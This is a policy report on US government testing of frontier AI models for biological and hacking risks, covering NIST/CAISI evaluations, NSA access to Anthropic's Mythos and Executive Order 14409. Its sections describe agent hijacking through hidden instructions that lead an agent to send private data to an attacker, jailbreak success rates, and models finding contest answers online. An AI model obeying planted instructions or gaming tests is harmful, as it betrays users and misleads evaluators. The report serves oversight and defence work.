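People have to use a model's advice before it can cause harm, so some researchers test how well people perform with a model's help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based work as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

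In a 2025 laboratory trial by the research organization Active Site, however, AI did not give novices the expected help with hands-on biology. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the participants' conversations with the models and found that frequent wrong advice from the models was a cause. This differs from the usual explanation, which is that novices lack tacit knowledge. Newer models gave more accurate advice, so the trial is weak evidence that AI would fail to help novices today.

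Even a successful laboratory trial would use a harmless procedure, so it would not show how far the skill carries over to a weapon. Attackers also need to obtain materials and avoid detection, and they may already have other sources of help. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews the gap between what such tests measure and an estimate of actual risk.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends measuring how much a model adds to the tools an attacker already has, an approach that also appears in NIST's guidance for developers. Testers would specify the attacker and the harmful outcome, then measure whether the model removes a bottleneck and how much faster or more reliable the attack becomes. NIST can measure much of this with public tasks, but identifying the bottleneck may require the threat information that Homeland Security was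 supposed to provide.

An overall score may not show whether a model can answer questions about the steps that have stopped real attackers. Suppose that only 60 of DualChem's 600 questions concern those steps. A model that scores 67% gets 402 questions right and 198 wrong, so it could have answered all 60 correctly or none of them. An expert with access to the intelligence could tell NIST which 60 matter, but that list might be classified.

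## Cyber tests before June 2026: what NIST could do without secrets

NIST needs less help testing AI on hacking than on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, because software can score most hacking tests and most of the material for them is public.

### Why hacking tests need few secrets

Attackers get into computers through vulnerabilities, mistakes in software that let outsiders do things its makers did not intend. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. When a company fixes a vulnerability, it usually publishes a notice so that customers know to update. NIST runs the main US catalog of these flaws, the National Vulnerability Database. A tester can therefore set up an isolated computer with an old version of a program that still has a published vulnerability and ask a model to break in, without using secrets or harming anyone.

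Hackers also hold public capture-the-flag contests. The organizers hide a random string of text, the flag, where contestants can reach it only by getting past a computer's defenses. Software can score an attempt by comparing the submitted string with the right one, so a small team of testers can run each challenge many times. The organizers also record how long the fastest team took, which provides a rough human standard.

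By September 2025, NIST's CAISI had its own group of scientists with expertise in machine learning and cybersecurity, according to the agency's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025).

### The 2024 tests with Britain

The office, then called AISI, and Britain's AI Safety Institute first tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shortly before its release in October 2024. They turned the model into an agent that could use software tools on an isolated computer (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The model generated a command, the testing software ran it and returned the output, and the model used the output to select its next step.

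AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from four professional-level contests. It gave Claude ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Claude solved 13 of the 40, one fewer than the best comparison model, a difference much smaller than the margin of error.

The British institute used 47 challenges, including 32 that its own staff and outside experts had written privately. Claude solved 90% of those suited to a technical person with little knowledge of cybersecurity, but only 36% of those suited to someone with one to three years' experience in the field.

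US AISI and UK AISI published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* on November 19, 2024, the day before NIST announced the TRAINS taskforce. The institutes credited only their own staff with the testing.

A month later they published a similar test of OpenAI's o1. The model solved 18 of the 40 public challenges, while the best comparison model solved 14. The 18 included three cryptography challenges that no other model had solved. But neither o1 nor Claude solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

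US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* credits experts from the NSA and CISA with helping on AISI's cyber tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and Homeland Security with helping on its biological tests. All four agencies belonged to the taskforce, which was then four weeks old. The o1 test appears to be the only evaluation for which NIST has publicly named taskforce members as contributors.

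According to the technical report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), the cyber experts read transcripts of the models' attempts and gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the challenges were, and on what the models' strengths and weaknesses would mean for real attacks. This is a useful check on an automatic score that records whether a model found the flag, because an NSA analyst may know that the trick the model used stopped working on real networks years ago.

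The report omits the experts' opinions and the number of reviewers. Because the challenges were public, the agencies could help without supplying secret questions or a secure computer. NIST borrowed the experts' judgment, which may have drawn on classified experience, but the review is not evidence of a classified test.

The Energy Department is not among the agencies credited, which is consistent with the lack of any known nuclear test of o1.

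### Security work with OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2025 CAISI also tested how easily attackers could take over the companies' products. One concern was agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that an AI agent reads while working for its user. In NIST's example, the agent sends the user's private data to the attacker.

According to OpenAI, CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser for its user. CAISI's testers combined them with a hijacking attack that worked about half the time and would have let an attacker control the agent's session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

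CAISI did this work with Britain's institute, and NIST names no US security agency as a contributor. Because the results were unclassified, CAISI could show OpenAI's engineers exactly how the attack worked, and they could fix the problem at once.

### Evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's other published cyber tests mostly cover Chinese models with open weights, which anyone can download. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, for example, on its own cloud servers, so it needed neither an agreement with the developers nor access to a classified system. Kimi K3 was an exception, because CAISI and Britain's institute published their results before Moonshot was due to release the weights. NIST said the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run. The table covers all the published evaluations that measured hacking ability.

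| Model | Published | Hacking result | US agencies credited besides NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | November 2024 | 13 of 40 public challenges | None |
| o1 | December 2024 | 18 of the same 40 | NSA and CISA |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | September 2025 | 37% on CVE-Bench, against 67% for Anthropic's Opus 4 | "Other federal agencies," unnamed |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | 51% on CVE-Bench | None |
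| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 32% of 285 contest challenges, against 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | None |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 39% of the same 285 | None |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack, against 28.5 for the best US models | None |

The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025 is the only evaluation besides o1's with any sign of help from other agencies. According to NIST, CAISI used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and "other federal agencies." NIST did not identify the agencies or the benchmarks they worked on. The NSA could have helped write hacking tasks, or another agency could have helped with something unrelated to security.

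That evaluation also tested safeguards. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow an attacker's instructions. When testers used a common jailbreak (wording a request to get around a model's safeguards), the DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

By the summer of 2026 CAISI was using harder tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University based on 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable version and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. Software checks how far the model got, from crashing the program to running the attacker's code.

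GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, about half GPT-5.5's score. It refused most openly malicious requests, but in a separate test of its safeguards it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks. A safeguard that responds mainly to malicious wording would do little to stop an attacker who describes the work as ordinary security research.

CAISI and its British counterpart reached similar conclusions about how far the Chinese models lagged. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the leading closed models. CAISI estimated a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months, but its estimate also covered mathematics, science and other subjects. Public tests therefore seem to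 work well for comparing one model with another.

### What public tests could not measure

These tests are weaker evidence of what a model could do to a real network. In the Kimi K3 evaluation, CAISI and the British institute used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which has about 20 computers and a 32-step route through them. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the route. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, and the best US models did so in six or seven.

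NIST warned that the simulation had no active defenders, did not penalize actions that would set off alarms, and contained a deliberately built attack route. On a real network, a model that tried every way in might alert the security team within minutes. NIST could add simulated defenders, but it would need to know how quickly real ones notice an intruder and which methods currently get past them. Private security companies can supply some of that information, and the NSA and US Cyber Command, which protect military networks and break into foreign ones, have the rest.

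Public challenges also lose value because their solutions end up online. CAISI examined transcripts of its Cybench tests and found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a challenge by finding the answer on the internet, and one in which OpenAI's o3 had. CAISI can cut off internet access, but the solution may still have been in a model's training data.

Zero-days, which are vulnerabilities the software's maker doesn't know about, would make a better test. The NSA discovers some of these, and the government has a formal process for deciding whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw secret for intelligence work. Suppose the NSA knew of 20 such flaws and a model found five. The agency would learn that the model could find new flaws and that it had missed 15. The NSA could not run this test on a developer's ordinary servers, because the choice of programs would reveal which ones had flaws.

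As a partial substitute, NIST can ask a model to search current software for flaws, have specialists check what it finds, and tell the software's makers. This requires no secrets and measures the model's ability to find new flaws. It doesn't show how many flaws the model missed, but it may be enough to establish that the model is dangerous.

Comparing a model with state attackers is harder to do in public. The British institute rates challenges on a seven-level scale, from no skill to that of a well-resourced nation state. In 2024 the institute had only two tasks at the expert level and none at the two nation-state levels. In the o1 report, it explained that automatic tests at those two levels are inherently difficult to build because such attackers are so sophisticated and well resourced.

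Without such a comparison, a high score is hard to interpret. An exploit that took a model six hours to build might be beyond most criminal groups but routine for a foreign intelligence service. In that case the model would help criminals a great deal but add little to the service's abilities. In February 2026, NIST advertised for a security-cleared specialist to connect its tests with real adversaries' methods, which suggests it considered this a gap in its expertise.

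### What the NSA and CISA supplied

The review of the o1 transcripts is the only help with a cyber evaluation that NIST has publicly credited to either agency. NIST named the NSA but no unit within it, so it is unclear whether the reviewers came from the NSA's AI Security Center, which was supposed to build the classified tests.

According to its web page, the mission of NSA's center, now called the *Super Intelligence Security Center*, is to promote the secure development and use of AI in national security systems and the defense industry. In April 2024, for example, it published advice with CISA and allied agencies on how to run AI systems securely. The center was not created mainly to test commercial models for danger, but President Biden's memorandum added the task of measuring how much a model could help an attacker.

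There is no public evidence that the NSA met its February 2025 deadline for building classified tests, or that it was running such tests regularly by May 2026. It could have done both in secret, but a later order suggests that any tests it had were not ready for wide use. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the security agencies to create classified tests for identifying models with dangerous hacking abilities. They probably would not have needed that order if a suitable test had been in regular use. The NSA might still have had an earlier test that did not fit the new purpose.

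Two months later the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models" and that many conversations with companies were under way. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that Kosiba did not disclose whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model.

CISA, Homeland Security's cyber agency, might have been a more natural partner for NIST because it helps protect civilian agencies and companies such as banks and power plants, and much of what it knows about attackers is unclassified. But it had few people to spare. By April 2026 it had lost more than a third of its workforce, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and its acting director, Nick Andersen, had told Congress that its resources were "more limited than I would like."

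### Who had access to Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. It withheld the model from the public because the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities, but gave it to about 40 organizations, only 12 of which it named, so they could find flaws in their own systems. Several agencies urgently wanted to know what this one model could do, which tested the government's arrangements.

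Anthropic briefed CISA and the Commerce Department on Mythos' capabilities in April. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the NSA was using the model by April 19, even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. CAISI was reportedly testing the model by April 21, but CISA still could not use it. A week later, Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) described access across the government as a "patchwork" that still left out CISA.

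CISA's exclusion was a practical problem because companies that run essential services look to it for warnings. It eventually got access, and The Next Web (2026) reported on June 24 that CISA and parts of the intelligence community had been testing Mythos. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, concluded that the government had been "largely unprepared" despite more than a year of warnings that models were approaching this level of hacking ability. It also counts CISA's late access as part of the problem.

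The NSA does not seem to have gained access to the model through CAISI. One of Axios's sources said the NSA was among the unnamed organizations to which Anthropic had given access. The NSA's British counterparts, by contrast, said they had access through their country's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). Like the NNSA before it, the NSA seems to have dealt with Anthropic directly, so NIST again had little to offer in exchange for a partner's secret knowledge.

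### What the agencies learned from Mythos

The NSA used Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft software and compared it with the agency's other tools (Curry, 2026, *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*). By August the agency was also trying the model on the defenses of US military networks and assessing whether it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One. NIST could not make this kind of realistic comparison. The NSA's work also differed from a standard test, which would give every new model the same tasks and produce scores that agencies could compare.

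One result became public in a misleading form. At a Senate hearing on June 11, Democratic senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An official later told reporters that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment, SecurityWeek reported. Outsiders could not check either account because the test was secret, yet judging the danger depends on knowing whether the model only found flaws or also broke in.

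CAISI published its own results for Mythos in July, as comparison figures in its report on GLM-5.2. It had run the model with the company's outer layer of safeguards switched off.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 57% | 41% |
| 285 contest challenges | 66% | 71% |

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes how skeptics had argued that Anthropic was exaggerating, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of hacking benchmarks. CAISI's scores support the skeptics on contest challenges, where the gap between the models is within the margin of error. But Mythos was clearly better at building exploits, which is closer to what an attacker needs. CAISI could establish this with public tests and without the NSA's help.

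The findings came too late to inform public debate in the spring. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, reported a significant improvement in multi-step attacks. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* stressed that the institute had not found the model able to reliably attack well-defended networks. CAISI may have given officials similar information privately.

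### How far CAISI's findings influenced decisions

CAISI was in a weak position when Mythos appeared. That April the White House removed CAISI's new leader, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because the administration was hostile toward Anthropic, where Burns had worked. Chris Fall took over while agencies were still negotiating for access to Mythos.

In June, shortly after Anthropic launched a successor called Mythos 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led the company to take its newest models offline. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people with access to the president. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while an economic adviser pushed other demands. By this account, CAISI's tests seem to have carried less weight than might be expected, given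 that NIST is part of Commerce. Fall was briefed on the technical findings and met with Anthropic and administration officials.

CAISI's results may have shaped what these officials believed about the model, since Transformer's account relies on press reports and unnamed sources. But there is no public sign that a CAISI finding changed the decision to impose or lift the controls. Transformer reached a similar conclusion about OpenAI's GPT-5.6, whose release the administration first delayed and then approved.

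The controls also disrupted the government's work. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, although the agency had permission to keep using Mythos on classified networks. The NSA had the secure computers and the knowledge of foreign attackers that NIST lacked, but it depended on a company for the model and on the Commerce Department for permission to use it.

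## Executive Order 14409: the NSA takes the lead in classified cyber testing

On June 2, 2026, President Trump gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the job of deciding which AI models are good enough at hacking to need special review. Until then, NIST had chaired the main joint testing group, the TRAINS taskforce, and the NSA had been a member. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA and two other agencies build a classified test of hacking ability and only have to consult NIST.

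The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about defending government and private networks. Only section 3 deals with testing models. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office with a few dozen staff, reportedly led much of the drafting, according to the newsletter horizonlaunchpad, in *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*

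### What section 3 requires

Trump gave the secretaries of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security 60 days, until August 1, to produce a "classified benchmarking process" and a voluntary framework for dealing with AI developers. The secretary of Defense was to act through the director of the NSA, and the secretary of Homeland Security through the director of CISA.

The benchmarking process measures how good a model is at advanced hacking. It includes a threshold, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model." The framework allows a developer to

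- ask the government whether a model still under development is covered,
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners," and
- help the government choose those partners, which get early access partly so that they can better protect critical infrastructure.

On both tasks, the three departments had to consult NIST, the president's science adviser and the White House chief of staff. The NSA director then decides which models count as covered models, after consulting others in the Defense Department, the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and CISA. NIST could comment on the design of the test, but it isn't on this second list and has no stated part in deciding how high a score is dangerous.

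The order's wording leaves some doubt about what the NSA director decides. The phrase "such a determination" follows a clause about setting the threshold, so it may refer only to that. The Federation of American Scientists takes it to include the decision on each model, which is probably right, since Trump did not assign that decision to anyone else.

Trump did not explain why the Treasury has a leading role, but one likely reason is that hackers often target banks. Section 2 also puts the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse that coordinates efforts to find software vulnerabilities and distribute fixes. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse. Like Biden's memorandum, the order relies on existing appropriations.

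Under its final clause, section 3 does not authorize a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model. A company can therefore skip the whole process, and officials cannot use section 3 to stop a release.

### One model's path through the process

Suppose an American company plans to release a new model to a group of banks and power companies on November 1 and to the public on November 20. In September, it asks the government whether the model is covered.

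The company can't tell whether its model is covered because the threshold is secret and officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate." The NSA has to test the model first. The order's access clause applies only to models that are already covered, so the company and the NSA would have to agree separately on access for that first test. If the threshold were 30 out of 50 hacking tasks and the model completed 34, the NSA director would consult the other officials and declare the model covered.

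The government's main period of access can then begin on October 2, 30 days before the banks and power companies receive the model. The order defines this period by the date of release to trusted partners, though press accounts often describe it as 30 days before release. In this example, the government has the model 49 days before the public does.

During October, government testers could find out which kinds of attack the model is best at, and the company could use their advice to improve its safeguards. If the testers find something alarming, they can ask the company to wait, but the company may still go ahead on November 1.

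The NSA does not have to tell NIST the threshold, the score of 34, or even that the model is covered. So NIST might be testing the same model that month under its own agreement with the company, using public hacking challenges, without knowing that the NSA had already classed the model as dangerous.

### NIST's position before and after

| | Before June 2026 | Under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Classified cyber tests | NSA, in coordination with NIST | Treasury, NSA and CISA, after consulting NIST |
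| Deciding which models need review | No formal category | NSA director |
| Joint work | NIST chairs a taskforce that includes the NSA | No stated role for the taskforce |
| Government contact for developers | NIST | "The Federal Government" |
| Results of other agencies' tests | Due to NIST within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules | No duty to send them to NIST |
| Subjects | Cyber, chemical, biological, nuclear and others | Cyber only |

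Biden had already assigned classified cyber tests to the NSA, so the order took away NIST's central role in the system rather than the tests themselves. The 30-day sharing rule ended three days later, when Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with Presidential Memorandum 11.

According to its web page, NIST's office, now called CAISSI, leads only "unclassified evaluations" of national-security risks. This limit dates from 2025, before the order, but it matters more now that the government uses a classified score to decide how to treat a model. NIST's list of the office's tasks also includes leading assessments of American and rival countries' systems, with no mention of classification. On paper, the office could still take part in classified work if another agency invited it.

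The two arrangements could also coexist. The order tells the three departments to coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate," which would allow the NSA to use the taskforce for advice, though there is no public sign that it has.

### The August framework

On August 3, 2026, a White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline. The official's statement did not cover the classified benchmark, which was due the same day. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and the official said "many more" companies were involved in the discussions.

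According to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), White House staff went over the framework the next day with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

The administration decided not to publish the framework. Outside experts had expected to read it because Trump had required secrecy for the benchmarking process but not for the framework. The official told Axios that the framework was unclassified, but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." CBS News (2026) reported that the text was still unpublished more than a month later.

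The public knows the framework's contents only from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. They told Axios that a covered model is closed (the developer keeps the weights private), has "state-of-the-art" abilities, and poses national-security risks. The framework apparently does not clearly define those abilities or risks. While the government has a model, it must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it, and log their access in detail. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review. The sources did not name the offices, so NIST may be among them.

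Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. Testing late is more accurate because a model's abilities can change a good deal in the last months of training, but it leaves the developer less time to fix what the testers find.

Leaving out open models is harder to justify on security grounds. A company can change or switch off a closed model if it finds a problem after release, but nobody can recall an open model's weights once people have copied them, so a review before release is worth more for open models. The omission may have had only a modest effect in 2026, because the best open models were several months behind the best closed ones at hacking, so the government would already have tested closed models with similar abilities. But those tests would not show how easily someone could remove an open model's safeguards.

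The secrecy also favors companies that were at the meeting, which can prepare for a review while others have to guess whether their next model will need one. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. American allies also lacked information. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. In early September, Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism of the framework from the advocacy group Protect Democracy.

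Part of the secrecy is reasonable. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that detailed benchmarks for offensive hacking could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems. A public threshold would also tempt developers to stop just below it. These are reasons to keep the test questions and the threshold secret, but they don't explain why a company can't read the rules on how long a review lasts, who may use the model, or how the government protects the company's trade secrets.

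### What the NSA has done since

In August, amid talks with developers about the voluntary testing program, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, spoke of wanting access to "all the models" (Bennet, 2026, *Tim Kosiba*). Access could mean using a model on the company's servers, installing it on government computers, or using it to test the defenses of classified networks.

The NSA would normally need a model on its own computers to test the model's capabilities in secret, but it could often use the company's service to decide whether to buy it. Kosiba was speaking about both the testing program and the agency's wish to acquire AI faster, so the remark does not establish that the NSA was seeking every model to run the classified benchmark on it.

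The strongest evidence that the NSA is running reviews came in December, when VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them. VandeHei wrote that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models," but did not identify the models or the people who described the reviews, or report whether the NSA had used the benchmark.

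In the most concrete case, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and NIST's office that they were making unexpectedly fast progress with their models on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The companies told NIST's office as well as the NSA, which suggests that the office still had a part in sensitive discussions, at least on encryption, where NIST sets the public standards.

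If VandeHei's account is right, the process is less voluntary in practice than the order describes. Section 3 gives officials no power to reject a model. They may simply have asked, and the companies may have agreed. But the companies also knew that export controls had led Anthropic to take its newest models offline in June, and a developer that fears such controls has good reason to treat a request from the NSA as an order. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, described the Anthropic episode as a "chaotic federal ban" on foreign users and suggested that it might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI. The Congressional Research Service advised Congress to consider how such action might affect companies' compliance.

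On October 4, Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, who oversees the NSA, leads it with other officials, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Trump said it would coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Its announced tasks include reaching out to consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

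None of these tasks is testing. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted at the launch that Trump had not specified the Force's powers. VandeHei infers that the NSA's hidden work on models "almost certainly" influenced Trump's choice of Clayton, but this doesn't show that the Force itself reviews models. As the NSA's overseer, Clayton could influence its reviews without the Force having any role in them.

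### The halt on publication

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told NIST's office, then called CAISI, to pause its public reports on AI models. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross among the officials. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and the instruction is not public.

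News reports give two reasons for the pause. One is that the agencies were still implementing the order. *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) gives the other, national security. The first reason would no longer apply once the new system was working, while the second could justify silence indefinitely.

The Standing also overstates how much the public lost, because it treats CAISI's 40-plus completed evaluations as published. Most of CAISI's work on American models was private before the halt.

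On June 30 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let CAISI resume publishing, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd argued that public research by the center's experts helps American companies that build models and benchmarks compete. He asked for publication "to the extent possible," which would leave room for keeping dangerous findings secret. He sent copies of the request to the secretaries of the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security, among others.

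Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, raised a narrower complaint with Lutnick on August 13. CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Khanna's press release, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), connects this with the center's lack of a permanent leader. National security is a weak reason for withholding such findings, because anyone can download most of these models and ask them about Tiananmen Square, and the answers would not help someone carry out a cyberattack.

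By the time Khanna wrote, CAISI was publishing again, or had never completely stopped. CAISI dated its 21-page assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 July 8, only a month after the reported halt. NIST's list of the office's publications also includes

- the joint assessment with Britain of Kimi K3's hacking abilities, from July,
- a publication on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on August 14, and
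- advice on preparing for and responding to incidents while training or testing AI.

The office has also published a draft guide to measuring uplift, which is how much a model adds to what people can do without it. NIST is accepting comments on the draft until February 22, 2027. The Associated Press described the office in November as having stopped publishing its research, which seems too broad given this draft.

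NIST has not published an evaluation mainly about an American model since its test of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, so the halt may not be why none has appeared since June. The GLM-5.2 report includes hacking scores for Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as comparisons. If officials wanted to hide how good American models are at hacking, they did not enforce this consistently. They may have been more concerned about reports on unreleased models, which CAISI was not publishing anyway.

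NIST also continued to develop public testing outside the order. Defense One (2026) described AITE, a NIST program in which outside organizations supply datasets that are not available online, each with a task for the models to perform. Developers submit their models, and the first evaluations were to start in August. Using such datasets keeps models from relying on memorized answers, but it does not show how the tasks compare with real attacks.

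### The loss of two directors

NIST's office also kept losing its leaders during these months. In April, before the order, Commerce chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, then replaced Burns within days. According to the department, it picked someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Khanna's letter instead describes Burns as "ousted" four days into the job. The Washington Post reported that Burns had to resign after the White House realized the new director had worked for Anthropic, as summarized in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

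Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. That experience could have been useful to an office that depends on the department's laboratories. Fall resigned on July 20, 12 days before the framework was due. The reason is unclear from public accounts.

NIST kept its formal advisory role after Fall left, because the order requires the departments to consult NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who was still in place. But Raman was now also acting head of the office, and he had the rest of NIST to run. Because the departments can reject NIST's advice, NIST has a greater need for an expert leader with time to argue over details than it would if it could make the decisions itself.

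### The case for the NSA

The best argument for the change is that the NSA already has cleared staff, secure computers and knowledge of which methods get past real defenders, all of which NIST has been trying to borrow. The NSA can judge whether a method that worked on NIST's undefended simulated network would also work on a real network.

The NSA also has far more people than NIST. VandeHei reports that tens of thousands of military personnel, civilians and contractors work at the Fort Meade compound where the NSA has its headquarters. In its 2027 budget, NIST asked for 34 more posts for its whole AI office. Only a small share of the people at Fort Meade could test an AI model, but a few dozen of them would outnumber NIST's cyber team.

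VandeHei goes further and calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team top models. That claim is too broad, since the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency tested Claude in a top secret environment and NIST's office helped find serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent. But no other civilian or military office has shown comparable capacity for classified tests of hacking.

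In principle, testing is also faster when the agency that holds the classified information runs the test itself, because it doesn't have to negotiate a memorandum, clear a borrowed employee or decide what it may tell NIST. This would help developers with a release date to meet, too.

The NSA's record on speed is weaker. It is not known to have met Biden's deadline for classified cyber tests. According to Campus Technology, the administration had still not explained in August 2026 when testing under Trump's order would begin. VandeHei's report suggests that reviews were under way by December but does not state how long they take.

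### One agency sets and applies the standard

The main objection is that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' October 2026 proposal, Mingyan Liu calls this a "concentration of authority with no outside validation" and argues that it leaves nobody with the right technical expertise to catch mistakes.

The NSA could miss a dangerous model if it built its benchmark mostly from the kind of attack it knows best, which is quiet, long-term entry into a well-defended foreign network. A criminal gang that extorts hospitals uses cruder methods and does not mind being noticed. A model that was excellent at crude attacks could therefore score below the NSA's threshold and reach the public without a review. A CISA specialist might spot the problem, and CISA has a right to be heard, but the NSA director makes the final decision.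 Hospitals and independent researchers can't examine the test because it is secret.

The NSA also has its own uses for a powerful hacking model. It might be slower to object to a model it wants, or prefer not to disclose a vulnerability the model has found. There is no evidence that either has happened. Outsiders couldn't tell if it had, which is the usual reason for separating the people who use a product from those who certify it.

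The Congressional Research Service also warns that the process will miss models if major developers decline to take part, if the government defines covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to reveal the risks. It adds that collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems gives foreign spies a new target. The June order includes safeguards against this, such as nondisclosure rules and protection against dishonest insiders, but the public can't see how the framework applies them.

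The order also covers models based only on their hacking abilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, even if it was outstanding at virology and could help someone make a biological weapon. Presidential Memorandum 11 does not fill this gap. NIST can still test for biological and chemical risks under its agreements with companies, and the Energy Department can test for nuclear risks, but there is no comparable process for acting on the results.

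The Federation's remedy is to have the Defense Department appoint independent assessors. They would come from federally funded research and development centers. Liu suggests four:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

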